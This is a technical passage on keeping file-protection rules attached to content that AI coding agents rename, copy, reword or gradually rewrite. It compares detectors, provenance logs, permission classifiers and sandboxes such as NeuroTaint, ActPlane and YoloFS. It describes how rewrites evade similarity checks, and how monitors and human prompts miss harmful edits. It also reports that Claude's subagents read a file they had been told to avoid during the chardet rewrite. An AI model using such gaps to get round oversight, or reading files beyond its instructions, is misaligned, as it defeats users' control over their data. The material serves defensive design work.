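*Same Same But Different* (Maisch, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) shows how two small changes can break these runs. The example is a seven-line method that prints a number on each pass through a loop. The changes replace a `for` loop with a `while` loop and move an addition into the print statement. Both versions have 11 tokens and print the same numbers, but they share no run of four tokens. A detector that counts only runs of at least four tokens would give them a score of 0.

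Sağlam and Schmid (2025), in *Evaluating Software Plagiarism Detection in the Age of AI*, automatically applied refactorings at random positions in students' Java programs and measured how similar each result was to its original. The median similarity was between 14 and 35 per cent on four assignments. The program with the highest scores was by far the longest, a board game of about 1,500 lines.

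The changes included storing an expression in a new variable, swapping the two branches of a condition, and adding a method that returns a field. Developers make the same changes when tidying a file, so a low score is not evidence that anyone tried to disguise a copy.

### Programs rewritten by GPT-4

Sağlam and Schmid also had GPT-4 rewrite students' programs. They applied each of 15 prompts to five programs from each of five assignments. The prompts ranged from minor structural changes to a complete reimplementation. For comparison, they removed known plagiarism and scored pairs of programs written by different students for the same assignment.

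They tested JPlag alone and with match merging, a defence that joins neighbouring matches separated by a short gap. The table shows median similarity in per cent.

| Assignment | Rewrite and its source | Two students' programs | Rewrite and its source, with merging | Two students' programs, with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanning tree (Java, 85 lines) | 67 | 0 | 84 | 7 |
| Social network search (Java, 131 lines) | 55 | 5 | 74 | 6 |
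| Homework 5 (C++, 123 lines) | 41 | 12 | 51 | 14 |
| Tic-tac-toe (Java, 236 lines) | 28 | 6 | 39 | 8 |
| Homework 1 (C++, 282 lines) | 20 | 10 | 23 | 13 |

Most rewrites of the two shortest Java assignments were still easy to recognise. On Homework 1, a quarter of the rewrites scored below 9.7 per cent, less than the median for two students who worked separately. Match merging hardly helped there, because it raised the scores of unrelated programs almost as much as those of the rewrites. The assignment affected the scores more than the prompt did.

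GPT-4, a 2023 model, failed in more than 50 attempts to produce a valid rewrite of three programs of over 300 lines each. Current coding agents can rewrite whole libraries, so these scores probably overstate how much of the original remains after a thorough rewrite today.

Sağlam and Schmid also measured the similarity between programs that GPT-4 wrote separately, which can cause false matches. They had GPT-4 write 50 programs for each of three assignments from the description alone. The median similarity between two of these programs was 20 to 33 per cent, compared with 0 to 6 per cent for two students' programs. For tic-tac-toe, a threshold low enough to catch half of the rewrites would also match more than a quarter of the pairs of separately written GPT-4 programs.

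If a model wrote the protected file, the same model may produce similar code for another project without having seen that file. People's programs can also resemble each other by chance. According to *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025), the similarity checker MOSS can report high similarity across many students' programs even when nobody has colluded.

Detecting that a model wrote a file doesn't show which file the model worked from. Detectors of model-written code are also unreliable and prone to false positives, according to *PasteTrace* (2025).

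### Undoing known changes before the comparison

Match merging requires no assumptions about how the code changed. Other defences first reverse particular changes, as a tool can strip white space before hashing a file.

Token sequence normalisation removes statements that have no effect and puts independent statements in a fixed order. Sağlam and Schmid tested it on Java programs with automatically inserted useless statements, where it raised the median similarity to the source from between 5 and 20 per cent to between 97 and 100 per cent. It did not improve the results for refactored programs or GPT-4's rewrites.

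Maisch and colleagues built a more general normaliser, Nocte. It converts each program into a graph that records its syntax, the order in which its parts run and which values depend on which others. Nocte then applies 14 rules repeatedly until none of them applies. For example, it turns every `for` loop into a `while` loop and replaces a variable that is used only once with its value. In the seven-line example, this makes the two versions identical. JPlag then compares the normalised programs as usual.

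With Nocte, the median score of true copies among refactored programs was 76 to 92 percentage points above that of unrelated programs, compared with 23 to 39 points with match merging. The test favoured Nocte because it used only refactorings that Nocte's rules can reverse. On 240 rewrites by GPT-4, Nocte made little difference, and no method clearly separated the rewrites from unrelated programs. Normalisation works when someone has written a rule for each likely change, but a language model makes a much wider range of changes.

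The defences can still make evasion easier to notice. In another test, Sağlam and Schmid used a program that inserts useless statements until JPlag's score falls to 25 per cent. Against JPlag alone, it had to roughly double the size of small C++ programs. With token sequence normalisation and match merging, the typical program had to grow to more than four times its original size, which a person would see at once.

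### Comparing what the code does

According to *Evaluating Small-Scale Code Models for Code Clone Detection* (2025), traditional methods perform well on clone types 1 to 3 but struggle with type 4, where little surface similarity remains. A tool can instead use an embedding model, which turns each piece of code into a list of numbers so that pieces with similar meaning get similar lists. It can also ask a language model whether two pieces do the same thing. *Bidirectional Code Reuse in Software Redesign* (2026) used a detector of each kind alongside older ones that compare text, tokens or graphs.

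The main problem for a protection rule is that two programs can do the same thing without one being derived from the other. If two students solve the same assignment independently and their programs share no similar code, the programs are type 4 clones, and a perfect clone detector would report them. If the rule is meant to protect one student's text, that report is a false match. A high score on a clone detection test therefore doesn't mean that a detector is suitable for protecting files. Someone would have to test it on independent solutions to the same task and count every match as an error.

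These detectors may also depend too much on wording. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tests this by changing code without changing its behaviour, such as by renaming a local variable. If a detector correctly recognised a pair before the change but not after, it was relying on the wording.

Meaning is easier to compare in a configuration file. A tool can read `config/service.conf` and a candidate file as lists of settings and compare the values, even if the agent has reordered the lines or converted the file to another format. If the agent has rewritten the settings as prose, the tool can still search for distinctive values such as a password. It should ignore common values, because thousands of unrelated files contain the same port number.

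### The rewrite of chardet

Chardet is a Python library that works out which character encoding a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, which requires anyone who publishes a modified version to keep the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who has maintained chardet since 2012, wanted it added to Python's standard library, but the LGPL prevented this.

The chardet changelog dates version 7.0.0 to March 2, 2026, and describes it as a ground-up rewrite. Blanchard produced it in five days with Anthropic's model Claude. He released it under the MIT licence, which has very few conditions, and later switched to 0BSD, which has even fewer. According to Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, Pilgrim objected two days after the release. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, quotes Pilgrim's argument that the maintainers had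 no right to change the licence. Pilgrim considered their claim of a complete rewrite irrelevant, because they had had "ample exposure" to the original code.

Blanchard replied with similarity scores, some of which the table shows as percentages (Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*). Copydetect is a program that uses winnowing.

| Versions compared | JPlag, average | JPlag, maximum | Copydetect, average |
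|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.08 | 99.11 | 93.75 |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.30 | 80.05 | 67.35 |
| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04 | 1.30 | 3.30 |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.00 |

JPlag's average takes the size of both programs into account, while its maximum divides the matching tokens by the size of the smaller program. The two figures are therefore far apart for version 6.0.0, which kept the old detection code but added so much other material that the average fell to 3.30 per cent. The maximum of 1.30 per cent is the more useful figure for version 7.0.0 because that version has about 4,000 lines, compared with 293,000 in version 6.0.0.

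That 1.30 per cent comes from three matches totalling 47 tokens: import statements, the setup of a command-line program, and a list of short values that happened to resemble unrelated code. Copydetect's highest score for a single file was 59 per cent, for a three-line start-up file of a kind common in Python packages. It also found two more substantial overlaps, a method of counting null bytes and a table of equivalent encodings. Blanchard argues that any library for this purpose would need something similar.

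He doesn't claim that the rewrite was a clean-room implementation, in which one team describes what a program does and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new one. He argues that clean-room methods are only a way to ensure that the new code is independent, and that the scores and the new architecture show its independence directly.

The scores didn't settle the dispute, partly because they measure shared text and structure but not how the new version came about. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different language, would also score low, yet most people would consider it derived from the original.

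Blanchard told Claude not to look at the old chardet code during the rewrite, but he made exceptions for some files that he had mostly written himself. After the new detection code was finished, Claude's subagents also read one 567-line file in full without being asked to. Claude had almost certainly seen chardet in its training data too, since it could describe the old design from memory in detail, although with errors.

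The legal test also differs from what JPlag measures. Blanchard describes a test in which American courts set aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the task dictates, then ask whether the protected structure of the old program survives in the new one. He notes that no court has yet ruled on a rewrite made with AI. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, saw no current basis for requiring that licence, because nobody had identified protected material from earlier versions in the new version. Meeker thinks he is probably right about copyright. Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite but found the arguments on both sides credible.

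A rule that protects information would need yet another test. Blanchard reports that some tables of substitute characters are identical in the old and new code, and that Claude took them from one of the old files. He considers this harmless because the tables contain only facts about encodings. If those facts had been confidential, the new code would have leaked all of them, and the leak would not have been apparent from a JPlag score of 1.30 per cent.

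### Gradual change

Long before the rewrite, chardet had lost most of its original text through ordinary maintenance. Blanchard used `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line, to count the lines attributed to Pilgrim. The count fell from 7,188 in version 1.0 to 1,207 in version 6.0.0, about 17 per cent of the original. The true figure may be higher, because the command, as he ran it on the old versions, doesn't follow code that moved between files. Yet most pairs of consecutive old releases had an average JPlag similarity of 81 to 99 per cent.

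The same thing can happen to `config/service.conf` within an afternoon. Suppose an agent edits it five times, each time changing 30 of its 100 lines, chosen at random. After *n* edits, each original line has a 0.7ⁿ chance of being unchanged.

| Number of edits | Lines shared with the previous version | Original lines left, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 49% |
| 3 | 70% | 34% |
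| 4 | 70% | 24% |
| 5 | 70% | 17% |

How much of the original remains depends on which lines the agent edits. If it keeps changing the same 30 lines of a 100-line file, the fifth version still has 70 per cent of the original. If it changes 30 lines each time but starts with untouched ones, none of the original is left after the fourth edit.

A tool that compares each version with the original will eventually miss a match. At git's default threshold of 50 per cent, the second version in the table has about a 40 per cent chance of matching, and the third is almost certain to fail. This is a particular problem if the user approved the edits. The fifth version may hold the passwords now in use, but an exact copy of it shares only about 17 per cent of its lines with the stored original.

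Comparing each version with the previous one avoids this, because the score is 70 per cent every time. However, this puts no limit on how far the file can change overall, so the rule may still cover the file when none of the protected text is left. That is a false match if the rule was meant to protect that text.

Errors also accumulate along the chain. If a tool finds the right successor 98 per cent of the time, it has about a 36 per cent chance of making no mistake in 50 steps. After a false match, the protection doesn't return to the right file by itself.

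A chain can also break at a single large revision. Using JPlag's average and a threshold of 50 per cent, a tool would have followed chardet through 11 consecutive comparisons and then lost it at version 3.0.0, which scored 37 per cent against its predecessor. Copydetect, which uses winnowing, gave the same two versions 72 per cent, so a tool using that method would have kept following chardet.

Comparing a file with its previous version suits a rule that protects a live document, where the current text matters most. For a rule that protects confidential text, the tool should keep the original as a reference and add later versions, as it would with content hashes. In both cases, if the tool automatically updates the reference after every edit, the agent's own changes gradually determine what the rule protects.

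## Combining the mechanisms and setting thresholds

No single mechanism recognises a protected file after every kind of change without also matching many unrelated files, so a practical tool will usually combine several. The table compares seven mechanisms on the running example, for a rule that protects the content of `config/service.conf`. A match means the mechanism recognises the file that now holds this content (the renamed file, the copy or the reworded version).

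The results assume a threshold of 50 per cent for git and for fingerprint containment, with passages of 25 characters. They also assume that someone has added the new file to git, that it stays on one file system, that the inode check includes the generation number, and that the log began before the agent first read the file.

| What the agent does | Path | Exact hash | Git, default | Git with `-B` and `-C` | Fingerprint containment | Inode | Provenance log |
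|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renames the file | miss | match | match | match | match | match | match |
| Renames it and changes 30 lines | miss | miss | match | match | match | if edited in place | match |
| Renames it and changes 60 lines | miss | miss | miss | miss | match | if edited in place | match |
| Renames and re-indents it | miss | if the tool strips white space | miss | miss | if the tool strips white space | if edited in place | match |
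| Moves it, and another file takes its name | miss | match | miss | match | match | match | match |
| Copies it | miss | match | miss | with `--find-copies-harder` | match | miss | match |
| Rewords it and deletes the original | miss | miss | miss | miss | miss | miss | match |

By default, git recognises a renamed file with 30 changed lines but misses an identical copy, because it compares new files only with deleted ones. A whole-file hash stops matching after any edit, but it finds the copy if the tool hashes every new file. The `-B` and `-C` options add more old files to git's comparison but don't lower the similarity threshold, so git still misses the file with 60 changed lines.

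The inode results depend on how the editor saves the file, not on how much the agent changes.

The log matches in every row, but the table counts only missed matches, so a rule that treated every file on the disk as protected would do just as well. The path rule also does worse than its column shows, because in the fifth row it protects the unrelated replacement.

### Any match or several matches

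A tool can raise an alarm when any mechanism matches, which reduces missed matches but increases false ones, or only when several match, which has the opposite effect. The next table is based on invented figures. In this example, each of three mechanisms misses 20 per cent of derived files and wrongly matches 1 per cent of unrelated files, and their errors are independent.

| Condition for an alarm | Derived files missed | Unrelated files matched |
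|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, used alone | 20% | 1% |
| Any of the three matches | 0.8% | 3.0% |
| At least two match | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three match | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

The 0.8 per cent comes from multiplying the three miss rates (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), which is correct only if a miss by one mechanism doesn't make a miss by the others more likely. In practice it often does. When an agent writes a reworded version to a new file, the hash, the inode and nearly every line are different, so all three checks fail.

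Suppose that 10 per cent of derived files are reworded versions of this kind, and that each mechanism independently misses one in nine of the others. Each mechanism still misses 20 per cent overall, but an alarm that needs only one match now misses 10.1 per cent of derived files instead of 0.8 per cent. Adding a second hash or another line-based score would hardly change this figure. Adding a log would lower it, because a log fails for different reasons, such as a gap in the recording.

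Different mechanisms can also falsely match the same pair of files. A long licence notice shared by two unrelated files raises their git similarity score, ssdeep score and fingerprint containment. Requiring two of these measures to agree therefore removes fewer false matches than the table suggests.

Claude Code uses both kinds of combination in its auto mode, which lets the agent work without routine permission prompts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks the user's deny and ask rules first and then passes the call to a classifier, so either can stop it. The classifier has two stages. The blog gu-log (2026), which summarises Anthropic's evaluation, compares the first stage alone with both together. Adding the second stage lowered the false-positive rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent on 10,000 real tool calls, but raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases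 in which the agent had gone too far. The second stage thus removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms, but also about 11 per cent of the correct ones.

These figures concern risky commands, not copies of a protected file, and 52 cases is a small sample. An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a much higher miss rate, particularly because auto mode did not monitor some file edits. Those edits reached neither stage, so adding a third would not have helped.

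### When derived files are rare

Even a low false-match rate is a problem because most files that an agent writes are unrelated to the protected one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents write 20,000 files in a month and that 5 of them are derived from a protected file. Suppose also that a detector finds 95 per cent of derived files and wrongly matches 1 per cent of the others. On average, it raises 4.75 correct alarms and about 200 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of its alarms are correct.

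In general, if a share *p* of the files are derived, the detector finds a share *r* of them and wrongly matches a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For half of the alarms in this example to be right, the detector could wrongly match only about 1 in 4,200 unrelated files. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about software that detects break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. Because break-ins are rare, the false alarm rate limits the software's usefulness more than the share of break-ins it detects does.

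A log can narrow the tool's checks to files that agents wrote after reading the protected file, so that derived files make up a larger share of those checked. Suppose that only 400 of the 20,000 files were written after such a read, and that these include all 5 derived files. The same detector then raises about 9 alarms, of which 55 per cent are correct.

Two things can weaken this result. If the agent reads the protected file at the start of its work, the log rules out very few files. The 400 files may also resemble the protected one more than the average file does, because the agent wrote them for related tasks. If the detector wrongly matches 5 per cent of them instead of 1 per cent, it raises about 25 alarms, of which only 19 per cent are correct.

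*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a two-step audit of this kind. It traces untrusted data, such as a web page, to sensitive actions, such as sending an email. NeuroTaint first uses a graph of the agent's tool calls to identify which sources could have influenced an action. It then checks the action for a unique marker it had added to the source, strings shared with the source, and passages with similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would have done the same thing without that source.

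In 400 test scenarios, half with a real data flow, NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. FIDES, which relies mainly on labels and the path between tools, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Comparing content therefore removed most of the errors that a record of possible flows produces. Of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, 10 involved repeated paraphrasing or delayed reuse, so the reworded version of `config/service.conf` would be among the harder cases.

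About 92 per cent of NeuroTaint's alarms were right in a test where half of the scenarios contained a real flow. With the same error rates and only 5 derived files among 20,000, it would raise about 1,600 false alarms. The real figure would probably be lower, because the researchers included harmless scenarios that closely resembled real flows. Having a second language model review each alarm cut the false alarms from 16 to 0, but also reduced the number of real flows found from 187 to 179. Zero false alarms in 200 harmless scenarios is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, or 300 in 20,000 writes.

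A tool can use different thresholds for different files. NeuroTaint requires a similarity of 0.60 for ordinary text but 0.85 for text that the agent retrieved from memory. A file-protection tool could require 30 per cent containment for files that the agent wrote after reading the protected one, and 80 per cent for all others. Users would have to test such values on their own unrelated files.

### Before or after the operation

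A tool can check a path or an inode number before the agent reads, edits or renames a file, because it only has to look up the name or the file's record. It can also check a hash or fingerprints before the agent reads a file, by reading the file first. Before a write, it can check these only if the new text passes through it, as with Claude Code's Write tool. If a shell command produces the text, the tool usually can't check it until the file exists.

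Git detects renames only after they happen, because it compares finished snapshots. NeuroTaint also analyses an agent's work only afterwards. Recording the first read in a provenance log doesn't prevent it, but a tool can check the log before the agent's next step, such as sending a derived file to someone.

ActPlane (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the history of events in this way. A rule can name a source by its path. The kernel then labels every process that reads the source and every file the process writes. When a labelled process attempts something the rule forbids, ActPlane can block the operation before it happens, stop the process just afterwards, or only notify the agent. It doesn't examine file contents.

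In an evaluation on 38 rules from real projects, such as running the tests before every commit, ActPlane corrected 86 of 114 violations. It also wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 permitted runs, in 17 cases because the rule was too broad. A version that blocked actions without explaining why detected almost as many violations, but the agent complied in only 27 cases. A refusal should therefore tell the agent which rule applies and what it may do instead.

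### Refuse, ask, restore or record

The right response depends on how certain the match is, and on whether anyone can reverse the operation.

| Response | Suitable evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | an exact match, or a strong one when the harm is permanent | the agent opens an identical copy of a password file |
| Ask a person | a strong but incomplete match, with few alarms in total | a new file contains 60 per cent of the protected passages |
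| Restore from a copy | an unwanted change to a file with a saved version | a script overwrites the live settings |
| Record | a weak match | the log links two files that share no text |

The threshold for refusing depends on the time lost to each kind of error. If a wrongful refusal loses time *c* and a missed match loses time *C*, refusing is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is right exceeds *c*/(*c* + *C*). If a wrongful refusal wastes five minutes and a missed match wastes one hour, the threshold is about 8 per cent. Refusing is then worthwhile for the 9 alarms left after the log has narrowed the candidates, but not for the original 205. If someone would need ten hours to replace a leaked password everywhere, the threshold falls to 0.8 per cent and refusing is worthwhile in both cases. This calculation leaves out the risk that users switch off a tool whose alarms are wrong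 98 times out of 100.

Asking a person is a weaker check than it seems. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, but Hyrax, a software vendor, reports that Anthropic also tested people on dangerous commands. People stopped 143 of 1,053 (13.6 per cent), while Anthropic's classifier stopped 89 per cent. People stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to promote its classifier, so they need independent confirmation. If people stopped the same share in the invented example, they would stop fewer than one of the 5 derived files on average.

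*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system meant to reserve prompts for cases where an early decision matters. It can ask the user before the agent reads a sensitive path, because nobody can undo a read. It lets the agent change files but keeps the changes separate from the originals until the user approves them. After each command, the agent sees which files changed and can return to an earlier state.

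The researchers set 11 tasks in which a routine command also damaged other files. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in 8 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to notice than in a large project. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS with Claude Code needed 0.4 user decisions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and both completed nearly all the tasks. YoloFS attaches its permission rules to paths, but it also keeps a journal of renames that a tool could use to update those rules.

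Restoring a file requires a copy from before the change. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that logs a file's old content before each operation. Its quick undo covers only changes made through the agent's own tools, so OpenDev also takes snapshots of the project in a separate git repository. Git snapshots can omit ignored files, so anyone relying on them should check that they include the protected file.

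*AgentRewind* (2026) lists what its restore function can't undo, including network requests, calls to outside services and changes outside the working directory. The function also doesn't restore file permissions, except for whether a file is executable. A restored `config/service.conf` could therefore have the right text but be readable by more users than before. It may also have a new inode, and then an inode rule would stop matching it.

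### The cost to legitimate work

False matches do more harm during refactoring because it changes many files. An agent that renames a widely used function may rewrite 200 files. If the tool wrongly refuses each write with an independent probability of 1 per cent, the chance of at least one wrong refusal is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. The project may then have the old name in some files and the new name in others, and no longer compile.

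One refusal can also block more than one operation. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, counted 64 refusals during seven weeks of work with an agent on research code. In 54 of them, the agent had joined several commands in one line and only one command contained a forbidden item, but the permission rules refused the whole line. For example, a rule against deleting files also stopped the agent from configuring and compiling the program. Roy warns that the counts can't be used to estimate a rate. At least 4 of the 64 refusals concerned a protected target, and none blocked ordinary work on the protected files.

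Roy's compiler has to read the protected files, but the agent must not. A path, hash or inode number identifies the file but not the program that opens it, so a rule based on these alone would either stop the build or let the agent read the files.

Roy also found that two protected targets had separate lists of forbidden commands, and that 15 commands appeared on only one list. Roy now generates the rules from a single inventory. A tool that combines several keys could also use a single inventory, so that it updates every key for a file together.

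### Protecting derived files

A rule against reading needs to cover derived files, but extending it to every file that the log marks as derived would block far too many harmless ones. In the invented example, it would protect 400 files when only 5 contain protected content, and the agent could no longer reread most of its recent work. If another program read one of the 395 harmless files, everything that program wrote afterwards would become protected too.

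*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes a similar dilemma for untrusted data. Labels can get lost when a model paraphrases or combines its inputs. Treating everything derived from untrusted inputs as untrusted is safer, but it could prevent much of the agent's useful work.

Marking smaller units reduces the problem. *Compositional Exploits in Autonomous Coding Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes CompGuard, a safeguard that combines several of the keys in the first table. It identifies a file by its inode number and file system, links this to the path and content hash, and keeps a graph of how data moves between files. It splits configuration files into individual settings and marks only those that appear confidential. In `config/service.conf`, it would mark a password but not the port number.

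In the developers' own tests of CompGuard, marking whole files caused false alarms in 10 of 100 harmless programming tasks, and marking individual settings reduced this to two. In those two cases, CompGuard mistook a harmless certificate for a secret because certificates and secrets both look like random text. The tests also included 615 calls to cloud diagnostic tools, which raised no false alarms. CompGuard still marks the whole file when it can't split the format into settings. The tests don't measure how well CompGuard follows a protected file through renaming and gradual rewriting, and the published tests of ActPlane, NeuroTaint and YoloFS don't measure this for those systems either.

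*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) combines content hashes, a list of installed files and an audit log for a narrower purpose. It uses them to detect changes to the files that define an agent's behaviour, not to find edited copies of those files.

A tool can also let the agent read a derived file but restrict how the agent uses it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that, with a provenance record, a rule can depend on where a value came from and where it is going, as well as on the value itself. The agent could then continue to edit all 400 files in the project, and the tool would compare a file with the protected text only when the agent tried to send that file elsewhere. Sending 10 files would require 10 comparisons, and a false match would delay one transfer without interrupting the refactoring.
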